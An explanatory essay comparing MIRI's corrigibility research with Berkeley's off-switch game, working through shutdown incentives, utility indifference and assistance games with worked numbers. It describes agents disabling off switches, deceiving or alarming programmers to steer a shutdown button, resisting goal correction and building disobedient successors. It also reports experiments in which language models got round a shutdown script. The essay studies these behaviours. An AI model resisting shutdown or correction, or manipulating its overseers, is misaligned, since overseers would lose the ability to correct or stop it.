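# The off-switch game compared with MIRI's corrigibility problem

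## Why a goal-directed machine might resist being switched off

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design a capable machine that lets people switch it off. The problem arises when a machine can plan, because it may be able to disable the switch, copy itself to another computer or talk the operator out of pressing the button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a goal that would lead such a machine to accept shutdown, and reported that they had not found a satisfactory one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that a machine unsure of what people want would have its own reason to leave the switch alone.

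"The Off-Switch Game" quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Whether that would work depends on how a machine responds when it predicts that it is about to be switched off.

### Utility and expected utility

Both papers treat the machine as an agent, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines as an entity that perceives and acts. The term covers thermostats and corporations as well as robots, and an agent need not be conscious. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. An expected utility maximizer takes the action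 with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot has one task, to bring back coffee. Its utility function assigns 10 to hot coffee, 7 to lukewarm coffee and 0 to none. The near café serves hot coffee but is open only 60 percent of the time. The far café is always open, but its coffee is lukewarm by the time the robot returns. Going to the near café has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and going to the far one has an expected utility of 7. The robot goes to the far café because that option has the higher expected utility, which is all we mean when we say it "prefers" the far café.

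The 2015 and 2016 papers both model a capable machine as an expected utility maximizer. Russell traces this idea from Antoine Arnauld, who in the seventeenth century averaged outcomes by their probabilities, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the twentieth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. One condition is that preferences can't run in a circle. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis, and who therefore spends money travelling round and round. He predicted that self-improving machines would find and remove such inconsistencies in themselves and so become expected utility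 maximizers, though philosophers dispute this.

### What the off switch costs the robot

If the coffee robot has an off switch, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will press it during the trip, the expected utility of going to the far café drops to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. Disabling the switch before it leaves would cause a short delay that cools the coffee and lowers the robot's score by half a point, but would guarantee a score of 6.5, so the robot disables the switch. It would do the same whenever the chance of a press was above one in fourteen. If disabling the switch didn't lower the score, any chance above zero would be enough.

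A robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its utility function doesn't mention survival. Being off scores zero because the robot can't bring coffee while it is off. Omohundro made the same point with a chess robot, which rates actions that lead to unplugging very low because it can't play chess once unplugged. He later reduced the argument to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and complained that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic while very smart people kept arguing against it. The best-known version, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote it, is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The coffee example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he explained that a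 robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

Some AI researchers answered that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to value its own survival. Russell replied to one such sceptic, Yann LeCun, with a toy model, in an exchange reproduced in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* The agent's only reward comes from coffee, a human has a small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. This conclusion is correct for the model, and their disagreement is about how much a real machine would resemble it.

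The robot has a similar reason to resist changes to its goal. Suppose the programmers realize that they wanted tea and propose to edit the robot's utility function accordingly. The robot evaluates the edit with its current function, under which tea is worth nothing. Since the edited robot would bring tea, accepting the correction is about as bad as being switched off. Soares and colleagues describe the general case. An agent that maximizes a function U, and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function U\*, still evaluates the switch to U\* using U, and the switch scores poorly. So the agent may understand that its programmers made a mistake and still have an incentive to stop them from correcting it. It may even have an incentive to deceive them by behaving as though U and U\* were the same.

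Omohundro allowed three unusual exceptions to goal preservation. An agent would change its utility function if the function refers to its own stored form and is best satisfied by changing that form. An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a preference for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show its enemies the change to deter them.

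### How general the argument is

Soares and colleagues say that the incentive to avoid shutdown holds for "almost any" utility function. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the claim a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out. They model the agent's task as a network of states, with shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. For most possible reward functions, the best policy avoids shutdown, because shutdown makes every other state unreachable. In a simplified example, a machine can settle permanently into any of four states, one of which is "off". If each state is given a random score, "off" scores highest only a quarter of the time.

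A quarter is not zero, though, and nobody picks a machine's goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that randomly picked goals produce only a bias towards choices such as self-preservation, not a guarantee. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the distribution does not matter for many goals, because if a goal takes continued operation to achieve, shutdown before the end necessarily reduces its achievement. The same paper concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what a machine will do. The same seems true of the coffee example, where the robot would have left the switch alone if disabling it had lost the robot two points instead of half a point.

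Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection. A machine may have several goals at once, and respect for human preferences could be among them. Even if staying on serves one of these goals, it may not serve them as a whole, and showing that it does requires specifying the goals and how much weight each one has. The objection is strong against forecasts about machines in general. It is weaker when a designer has written down one particular utility function and wants to know what it rewards, as in the 2015 paper. The objection also suggests a possible solution, since a machine that gives enough weight to what people want might accept shutdown for that reason.

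A machine can also have an incentive to get itself switched off. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence how likely its shutdown button is to be pressed. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed to what it expects after a press will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably act to cause it. A robot that preferred being off would be useless, and it could be dangerous if misbehaving were the quickest way to get someone to press the button.

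Experiments on language models give the argument some support, though less than the headline figures suggest. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance vanished in three leading models once the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. Because the models had also been told to finish a task, much of what looked like self-preservation may have been confusion about which instruction took priority. These results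 neither confirm nor refute a claim about expected utility maximizers, because nobody has shown that the models are such agents.

### Evidence, and games of assistance

So far the robot has known its goal exactly. The Berkeley paper drops that assumption, and its argument requires some basic probability. Here, a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is in a claim. The prior is the agent's probability before it sees a piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Changing from one to the other is called updating. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how far to update, based on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rivals do.

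Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.7 to Harriet wanting coffee this morning and 0.3 to her not wanting it. It then sees her put the kettle on for tea, which she would do 20 percent of the time if she wanted coffee and 80 percent of the time if she did not. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for coffee and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for no coffee. The robot's probability that she wants coffee therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.

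Uncertainty about the goal makes no difference by itself. As Russell points out, a machine that can never learn more about its objective can replace the unknown objective with its average and act like any machine with a fixed goal. Uncertainty matters when the machine can still get evidence about what people want, and the main source of that evidence is their behavior.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model built around this idea. Russell and others now call the model an assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, share a single reward function. The human knows the function, but the robot has only a prior over the possible functions, which it updates by watching what the human does. The reward function is the human's, so a robot that learns that people like coffee in the morning should fetch them some,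 not start wanting coffee itself.

In their example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot cannot see. The robot watches her make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If it starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, which has an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for 90 of one kind. If it then sees her make two paperclips and infers only that θ is above one half, its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75, and 90 paperclips become the better choice, with an expected value of 67.5.

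But if θ is 0.51, ninety paperclips are worth only 45.9 to her, and she would have done better to make one paperclip and one staple, to signal that she cares about both almost equally. She would lose 0.02 by signalling and gain about 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot were not there is not always the human's best strategy. An assistance game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody writes teaching or learning into the rules.

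### The two papers

*Corrigibility* was written by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI announced the paper's release in October 2014, and Soares presented it at a workshop of the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The paper defines a corrigible machine as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, including attempts to change its goal or turn it off.

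*The Off-Switch Game* came from the university across town. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student there, and his three co-authors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, were his advisers, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. The four posted the paper in November 2016 and published it in 2017 in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

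The Berkeley group knew MIRI's work well. Hadfield-Menell gave a talk on the off switch at MIRI's offices on 8 June 2016, according to the programme of MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. The slides, titled *The Off Switch*, quote the 2015 definition of corrigibility and discuss MIRI's proposal to make the machine indifferent to shutdown, then present an assistance game as the alternative.

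Both papers consider a machine that could prevent a person from switching it off, but they give it different reasons to accept shutdown. MIRI's "Corrigibility" supposes that the machine's goal may be wrong and tries to rewrite its utility function so that it will obey the button anyway. In Berkeley's "The Off-Switch Game", the robot does not know the goal, so it treats a human's decision to switch it off as evidence about whether its plan was good.

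## MIRI's position: accept shutdown even when the goal is wrong

An off switch matters most when a machine has the wrong goal, and Soares and colleagues thought programmers were unlikely to get a complicated goal right on the first try. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell could discard a design like that, but a machine with at least human-level intelligence might be able to stop its programmers from discarding it.

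In later writing reproduced in the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's researchers describe corrigibility as a safety net for when a machine's goal is wrong. Developers need safeguards then, but the machine also has a reason to get around them. Soares and colleagues therefore wanted an agent that would accept correction even if it saw no mistake to correct. They thought failing to make an agent corrigible was reason enough to abandon a project or method.

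### What counts as corrigible

Their definition has four parts. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means building new agents only if they are corrigible too.

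Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that this definition is partly about what the agent is trying to do. An agent that leaves its off switch alone only because it hasn't yet found a way to disable it would not qualify.

For the same reason, Soares and colleagues reject penalizing the agent for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button or building successors without one. An agent with the wrong goal still benefits from hiding the mismatch, so it has an incentive to look for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues object to this search even if it is likely to fail, because they think it is a mistake to run code that looks for ways to harm its operators. They compare penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

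*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a small example of how such fixes go wrong. An agent has to cross a grid to reach a target, and on the way it passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designer penalizes the agent for refusing a request, its best plan is to detour to press the button first. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting requests, its best plan is to loop back and trigger one deliberately. The designer could penalize the detour as well, but only because the grid is simple enough for the designer to list every way of avoiding shutdown.

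### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues did not try to formalize the whole definition. They took one part of it, the shutdown problem, and looked for a utility function that would solve it. In their model, the programmers have a function U_N (N for normal), which is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and which they don't trust. They also have a function U_S, which rewards shutting down. The aim is to combine the two into a single function U that meets at least five desiderata:

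1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The fifth desideratum rules out a machine that is safe because it never does anything. Thornley (2024) gives a practical reason for requiring usefulness in *The shutdown problem*. If developers can make shutdown reliable only in useless machines, some may choose to build useful machines without reliable shutdown. The third desideratum is more open to dispute, and Thorstad leaves it out on the grounds that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

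In the model, the agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The agent assigns a probability to each observation given each a1, so it can choose a1 partly for its effect on the programmers. It finds the best a2 for each possible observation, then picks the a1 with the highest expected utility, assuming it will take the best a2 afterwards.

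### Why a fixed payoff fails

The simplest way to combine the functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns a fixed utility, c, to shutting down and less to anything else. The agent will then shut down after a press, which satisfies the first desideratum. The size of c matters because the agent can influence which function applies. If the agent had only U_S, adding a constant to it wouldn't change any of the agent's choices.

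Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 under U_N if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 percent chance of a press. The agent could instead spend some effort reassuring the programmers with a lie. That would reduce the value of its work to 9 and the chance of a press to 10 percent. Or it could spend the same effort alarming them, which would also reduce the value to 9 but raise the chance of a press to 90 percent. The expected utilities are:

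- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- reassure: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- alarm: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

Reassuring the programmers beats the default when c is below 7.75, and alarming them beats it when c is above 10.25. Between those values the agent does neither.

| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Default | Reassure | Alarm | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 | Resists shutdown |
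| 9 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Leaves the button alone |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Seeks shutdown |

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper proves that a lower threshold exists for any costly action that makes a press less likely. The threshold equals the value of the costly action minus p × χ / δ, where p is the chance of no press under the default action, χ (chi) is the cost of the manipulation, and δ (delta) is the amount by which the manipulation raises the chance of no press. In the example, the threshold is 9 − 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 proves the symmetric result for costly actions that make a press more likely, a case that Soares and colleagues consider potentially very dangerous.

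Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated both effects. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. It can also give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. When electric cars earned 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for a delay, and when they earned 2.5, it lobbied to bring the press forward. When they earned 2, the same as petrol cars before the press, it didn't lobby.

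In the three-action example, the programmers could set c to 10, the most that the agent can get if nobody presses the button. But the safe range shrinks when the penalty for manipulation is smaller. If lying to people or alarming them lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. Suppose c is 10 and good luck doubles the value of the agent's default action to 20 and raises the value of the other two actions to 19. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 15, and reassuring the programmers has 18.1, so the agent resists shutdown. If a setback instead reduces the default to 5 and the other two actions to 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and alarming the programmers is worth 9.4, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

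### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong had proposed a correction that adjusts itself. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website where MIRI researchers explained their work, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. The version in the 2015 paper adds a term, f(a1), to the shutdown branch:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N
- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a1)

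The correction should make the two branches equally good in expectation, whatever first action the agent takes. Writing E for expected value, that means:

E[U_N given no press, after a1] = E[U_S given a press, after a1] + f(a1)

Rearranging gives the correction:

f(a1) = E[U_N given no press, after a1] − E[U_S given a press, after a1]

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press.

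The programmers can define f without circularity, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time the agent chooses a2, the first action is in the past, and f(a1) is a constant added to the value of every option. The best second action after a press is therefore whichever one has the highest U_S, and the programmers can work that out without knowing f.

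In the running example, suppose U_S assigns a utility of 3 to shutting down. Then f is 10 − 3 = 7 for the default action and 9 − 3 = 6 for each of the others. The default action is now worth 10 and the others are worth 9, whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent chooses the default, and the chance of a press no longer affects its decision.

Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Theorem 3 shows that an agent that sees the button pressed acts as a U_S maximizer would, so it shuts down. Theorem 4 shows that it always prefers the first action with the higher expected U_N given no press, so it won't give up any of that expected utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 shows that until the agent observes the button, it behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press it, and if nobody does, it continues as a U_N maximizer.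 The agent meets the first desideratum and, on at least one reading, the fifth. The same theorems imply that it fails the other three.

### Successors that ignore the button

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent starting a construction project and writing the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it won't if that takes any extra time or computing power.

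Theorem 6 states this precisely. If one first action is better under U_N by a small amount ε (epsilon) and another is better under U_S by δ, the agent picks the first, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is. For example, suppose obedient machinery reduces the U_N score from 10 to 9.99, and U_S gives 3 to a clean shutdown and −997 to one that leaves the machines running. Then f is 9.99 − 3 = 6.99 for the obedient design and 10 + 997 = 1,007 for the disobedient one. After a press, adding f to the U_S score gives the agent 9.99 with obedient machines and 10 with disobedient ones, so the correction cancels the whole penalty for leaving the machines running.

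*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the agent to a gambler who divides $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box the gambler keeps, but the casino promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put all $100 in the red box, since anything in the blue box is wasted. The blue box stands for what happens after someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent is coordinating drones, it won't prepare in advance for them to land safely when someone shuts it down.

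The problem also applies to the agent's own code. Arbital's article notes that a self-modifying agent of this kind would not keep its shutdown function, because the correction would make up for any disaster that followed from removing it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a related weakness in a naive version of indifference, where the machine may avoid situations in which a button exists or turn itself into an agent without one. Soares and colleagues doubted that this failure was easy to repair, since the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They add that Armstrong's version avoids the failure, but its agent acts on false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

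### Pressing the button after bad news

Theorem 4 rules out the agent giving up utility to change the probability of a press, but not the agent changing which outcomes a press coincides with. Suppose the agent is waiting for a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, and the button is independent of the coin, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

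The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. Indifference compensates the agent with the same amount after a press. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 whichever way the coin lands, while watching is worth 5, so the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the probability of tails.

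This violates the third desideratum. The second fails by the reverse reasoning, because if an arm already presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent has an incentive to remove it. These incentives matter little with a coin, but they extend to people. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down whenever an event scores very well under the untrusted U_N, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach the button could commit to doing something destructive after every event that scores poorly under U_N, so that somebody else presses it.

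Arbital describes the same problem in a scheme where the agent treats the chance that the button is pressed as fixed at 25 percent. In one example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The agent then calculates that the chance of an impact is 25 percent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and expect a 75 percent chance of winning.

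Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable. They compare it to the philosopher David Lewis's complaint about evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect to be true on learning that one had taken it. Lewis called that "an irrational policy of managing the news." They suggest having the agent consider what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, instead of what is probably true given that it stayed unpressed. Jessica Taylor developed a version of this idea, causal indifference, in 2016. Carey and Everitt report that it also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building disobedient subagents, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

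### What the model leaves out

The 2015 paper leaves the shutdown problem unsolved. It studies shutdown because it is a crude form of correction that fits in a small model, with no expectation that anyone would use these methods to attach a button to a real machine. It also says that an eventual theory of corrigible reasoning will quite likely look nothing like a combination of two utility functions.

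"Corrigibility" also acknowledges that it assumes away a hard part of the problem by taking U_S as given. A program that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world can save itself to disk and turn off the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building is harder to shut down. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. The fourth and fifth desiderata also conflict, because making successors obedient takes time and effort that could otherwise go toward maximizing U_N. Requiring obedience "at all costs" doesn't settle how much effort to devote to it, since an agent could then waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

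In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's researchers say they later ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody came up with a really good idea. They defend the toy model by comparing it to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope. Anyone who can't solve that exercise, they argue, will have more trouble with a real slope. They regret naming the problem after shutdown, because they were interested in how a machine could let people's reactions change its preferences without manipulating those reactions or removing the mechanism that responds to them.

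The comparison with physics works only if expected utility maximization is a fair idealization of a capable machine. One reply to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that it describes people, animals and language models poorly, and that building it into the model may be what makes the problem so hard. Soares and colleagues had raised the possibility of abandoning the framework but did not know what could replace it. Thornley's theorems suggest that abandoning it would not be enough. They cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers, and indicate that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to get the outcome it prefers later.

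Holtman later proved that one construction satisfies all five desiderata in a large class of simulated worlds, provided that nothing in those worlds is hostile enough to break the agent's safety features. But in a subsequent paper, Holtman found a case where an agent satisfies all five and is still less corrigible than its designers would want. The list may therefore be incomplete, which Soares and colleagues had allowed for by calling it a minimum.

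Hudson instead gives the agent the power to refuse any correction without setting back its goal, so it has no reason to use other ways of avoiding correction that would set the goal back. The agent's new goal scores each action by how well it would turn out under the old goal if the agent refused corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. This agent would gain nothing from an arm that presses the button after tails, because the score already assumes that it ignores the press. Hudson's method meets every desideratum except the fourth, which requires an extension. The method also works only if every other way of blocking a correction would set the agent's goal back at least slightly.

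Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include an action that replaces all the agent's later rewards with a constant more than twice the usual maximum, so the result partly depends on how much reward that action offers. Nayebi instead scores deference, access to the switch, honesty, low impact and the task separately, and weights the scores so that the safety terms override the task. This is close to the approach that MIRI rejected, and the same objection applies if the agent can find a form of dishonesty that the honesty score misses. Nayebi accepts that the main remaining problem is learning accurate versions of these scores.

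### The argument against relying on uncertainty

Two years before the Berkeley group published its model, Soares and colleagues considered leaving the agent unsure about its own utility function. They concluded that it would still resist the corrections that matter most, even though it might seem easy to correct because it expects to learn more about what it should do.

MIRI argues that an uncertain agent needs some rule for working out the right behavior from what it observes. The programmers write that rule and can get it wrong. The agent's preferences may appear to change as it gathers evidence, but they change only in the ways the rule allows. If the programmers decide the rule is a mistake and try to replace it, the agent judges the replacement by the existing rule, so it has the same reason to resist as a robot that is certain it should fetch coffee.

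*Corrigibility* illustrates this with an example that it calls overly simplistic. Programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies people. They expect that if it does anything alarming, they can just tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it from drugging people.

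The agent can be eager to learn and still refuse to shut down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that opiates score 90 and stimulants 80, or the reverse, and that people without drugs score 50 in both cases. If it picks a drug now, it expects 85. If it runs a trial first, it can expect 90, so it runs the trial. But shutdown leaves people at 50 whichever hypothesis is true, so nothing it could learn about the two drugs would make shutdown the better option. The programmers' complaints don't help either, because the agent can accept that they are dissatisfied and conclude that they need drugs.

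The example shows that uncertainty about the utility function is not sufficient for corrigibility. It doesn't show that every kind of uncertainty fails, because all the agent's hypotheses share the mistaken assumption that people want internal satisfaction. An agent that gave some probability to people not wanting to be drugged could learn something from their attempts to stop it. The broader argument doesn't depend on this example. Programmers who can't write down the right goal may also be unable to write down the right way to learn it. MIRI's researchers later extended the argument to machines that have already learned everything they can about what people want.

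Soares and colleagues wanted a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, including in ways its designers did not anticipate. Arbital calls this the hard problem of corrigibility and describes an AI that "knows that it is still under construction." In 2015, Soares and colleagues wrote that nobody was close to formalizing it. Russell and MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire were more hopeful about uncertainty in a later research proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, which outlined the idea behind the off-switch game, that the agent can learn from a press of the button that it has got something wrong.

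## The Berkeley position: uncertainty about the goal makes deference worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the Berkeley group wrote *The Off-Switch Game* partly to translate some of the ideas in MIRI's *Corrigibility* into an assistance game. Russell had also been talking to AI researchers about existential risk, and he kept meeting people who did not see that giving a machine a task gives it a reason to stay switched on. The group hoped that some simple mathematics would settle the point. When asked whether the paper had persuaded the sceptics, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really" and explained that most had moved on to other concerns.

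### Three moves

The game has a robot, R, and a human, H. The robot is considering an action, a, which would be worth some amount, U_a, to the human. She can't write down her utility function, so nobody can simply program it into the robot, but she can judge a proposal when she sees one. The robot's goal is to maximize her utility. It starts with a prior over the possible values of U_a and moves first, with three options:

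- act (a): the robot goes ahead without giving the human a say, for example by disabling the off switch;
- propose and wait (w(a)): the robot tells the human what it would like to do, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off;
- switch off (s): the robot shuts itself down.

Being off has a utility of 0. This is only a choice of scale, and it means that U_a measures how much better or worse the action is for the human than having the robot off. The payoffs are:

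| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

The human and the robot always receive the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare them to a company and an employee, except that an employee has interests of her own and the robot has none. Any conflict between robot and human arises because nobody can specify in advance what the robot should do in every situation.

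The robot chooses whether to let the human decide, which may seem odd. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that the group wanted to measure a machine's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include a way of bypassing it. A robot that couldn't bypass the human would defer whether or not it had an incentive to.

The game is meant to stand in for more complicated situations, much as the Prisoner's Dilemma does. These could involve many people and machines, deception or physical force, and at the extreme H could represent the whole human race. The model ignores any utility lost by disabling the switch, and it assumes that the human knows what the robot plans to do.

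### Why deferring is never worse

The incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is the expected utility of proposing and waiting minus that of the robot's best alternative. Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U_a to her. Then:

Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The robot defers if Δ is positive and takes one of the other two moves if Δ is negative. If Δ is zero, deferring ties with the best alternative. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so Δ is also the smaller of these two amounts:

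- the gain over switching off, E[π(U_a) × U_a];
- the gain over acting, E[π(U_a) × U_a] − E[U_a], which equals E[−U_a × (1 − π(U_a))].

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper concerns a rational human, who lets the robot go ahead if U_a is zero or more and switches it off if U_a is negative. Suppose the action is worth 25 to her. If the robot proposes it, she agrees and gets 25, the same as if the robot had acted without asking. If the action is worth −25, she switches the robot off and gets 0, the same as if it had switched itself off. Deferring therefore always yields the larger of U_a and 0.

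The larger of U_a and 0 is never less than either one. Since this holds for every value of U_a, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities the robot gives to those values. So the expected utility of deferring is at least as high as that of acting or of switching off, which means that Δ can't be negative, as the first half of the theorem states.

The second half says when deferring is strictly better. With a rational human, the two gains become:

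- over switching off: the probability that U_a is positive, times its average size when it is positive;
- over acting: the probability that U_a is negative, times the average size of the loss when it is negative.

If the robot thinks the action could be good, deferring has a positive gain over switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by noting that U_a must then exceed some positive amount, u, with some positive probability, ε, so the gain is at least u × ε. The same reasoning shows that deferring has a positive gain over acting if the robot thinks the action could be bad. When the robot thinks both are possible, both gains are positive, so Δ is positive and deferring is its single best option.

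The robot's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. A robot that is 99 percent sure a bad plan is good will still propose it and wait, as long as it gives the other 1 percent to the plan being harmful and believes that the human will judge correctly. It also has no reason to get itself switched off, because a plan that might be good is worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell's slides for MIRI had set the goal of a robot that wants to let the human turn it off but otherwise wants to stay on. Designers don't have to tune a special payoff for shutdown, as they would for MIRI's agent, because the robot accepts being switched off for the same reason it does anything else, to benefit the human.

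### Booking a hotel

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking. In Neth's retelling in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), an AI assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice, but doesn't know how much she would like it. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely.

The average of the range is 10, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking, Alice approves it if it is worth more than zero to her, which has a 60 percent chance and gives her 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The gain comes entirely from avoiding bookings that Alice would regret. The booking has a 40 percent chance of being one of these,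 and their average utility is −20, so avoiding them adds 0.4 × 20 = 8.

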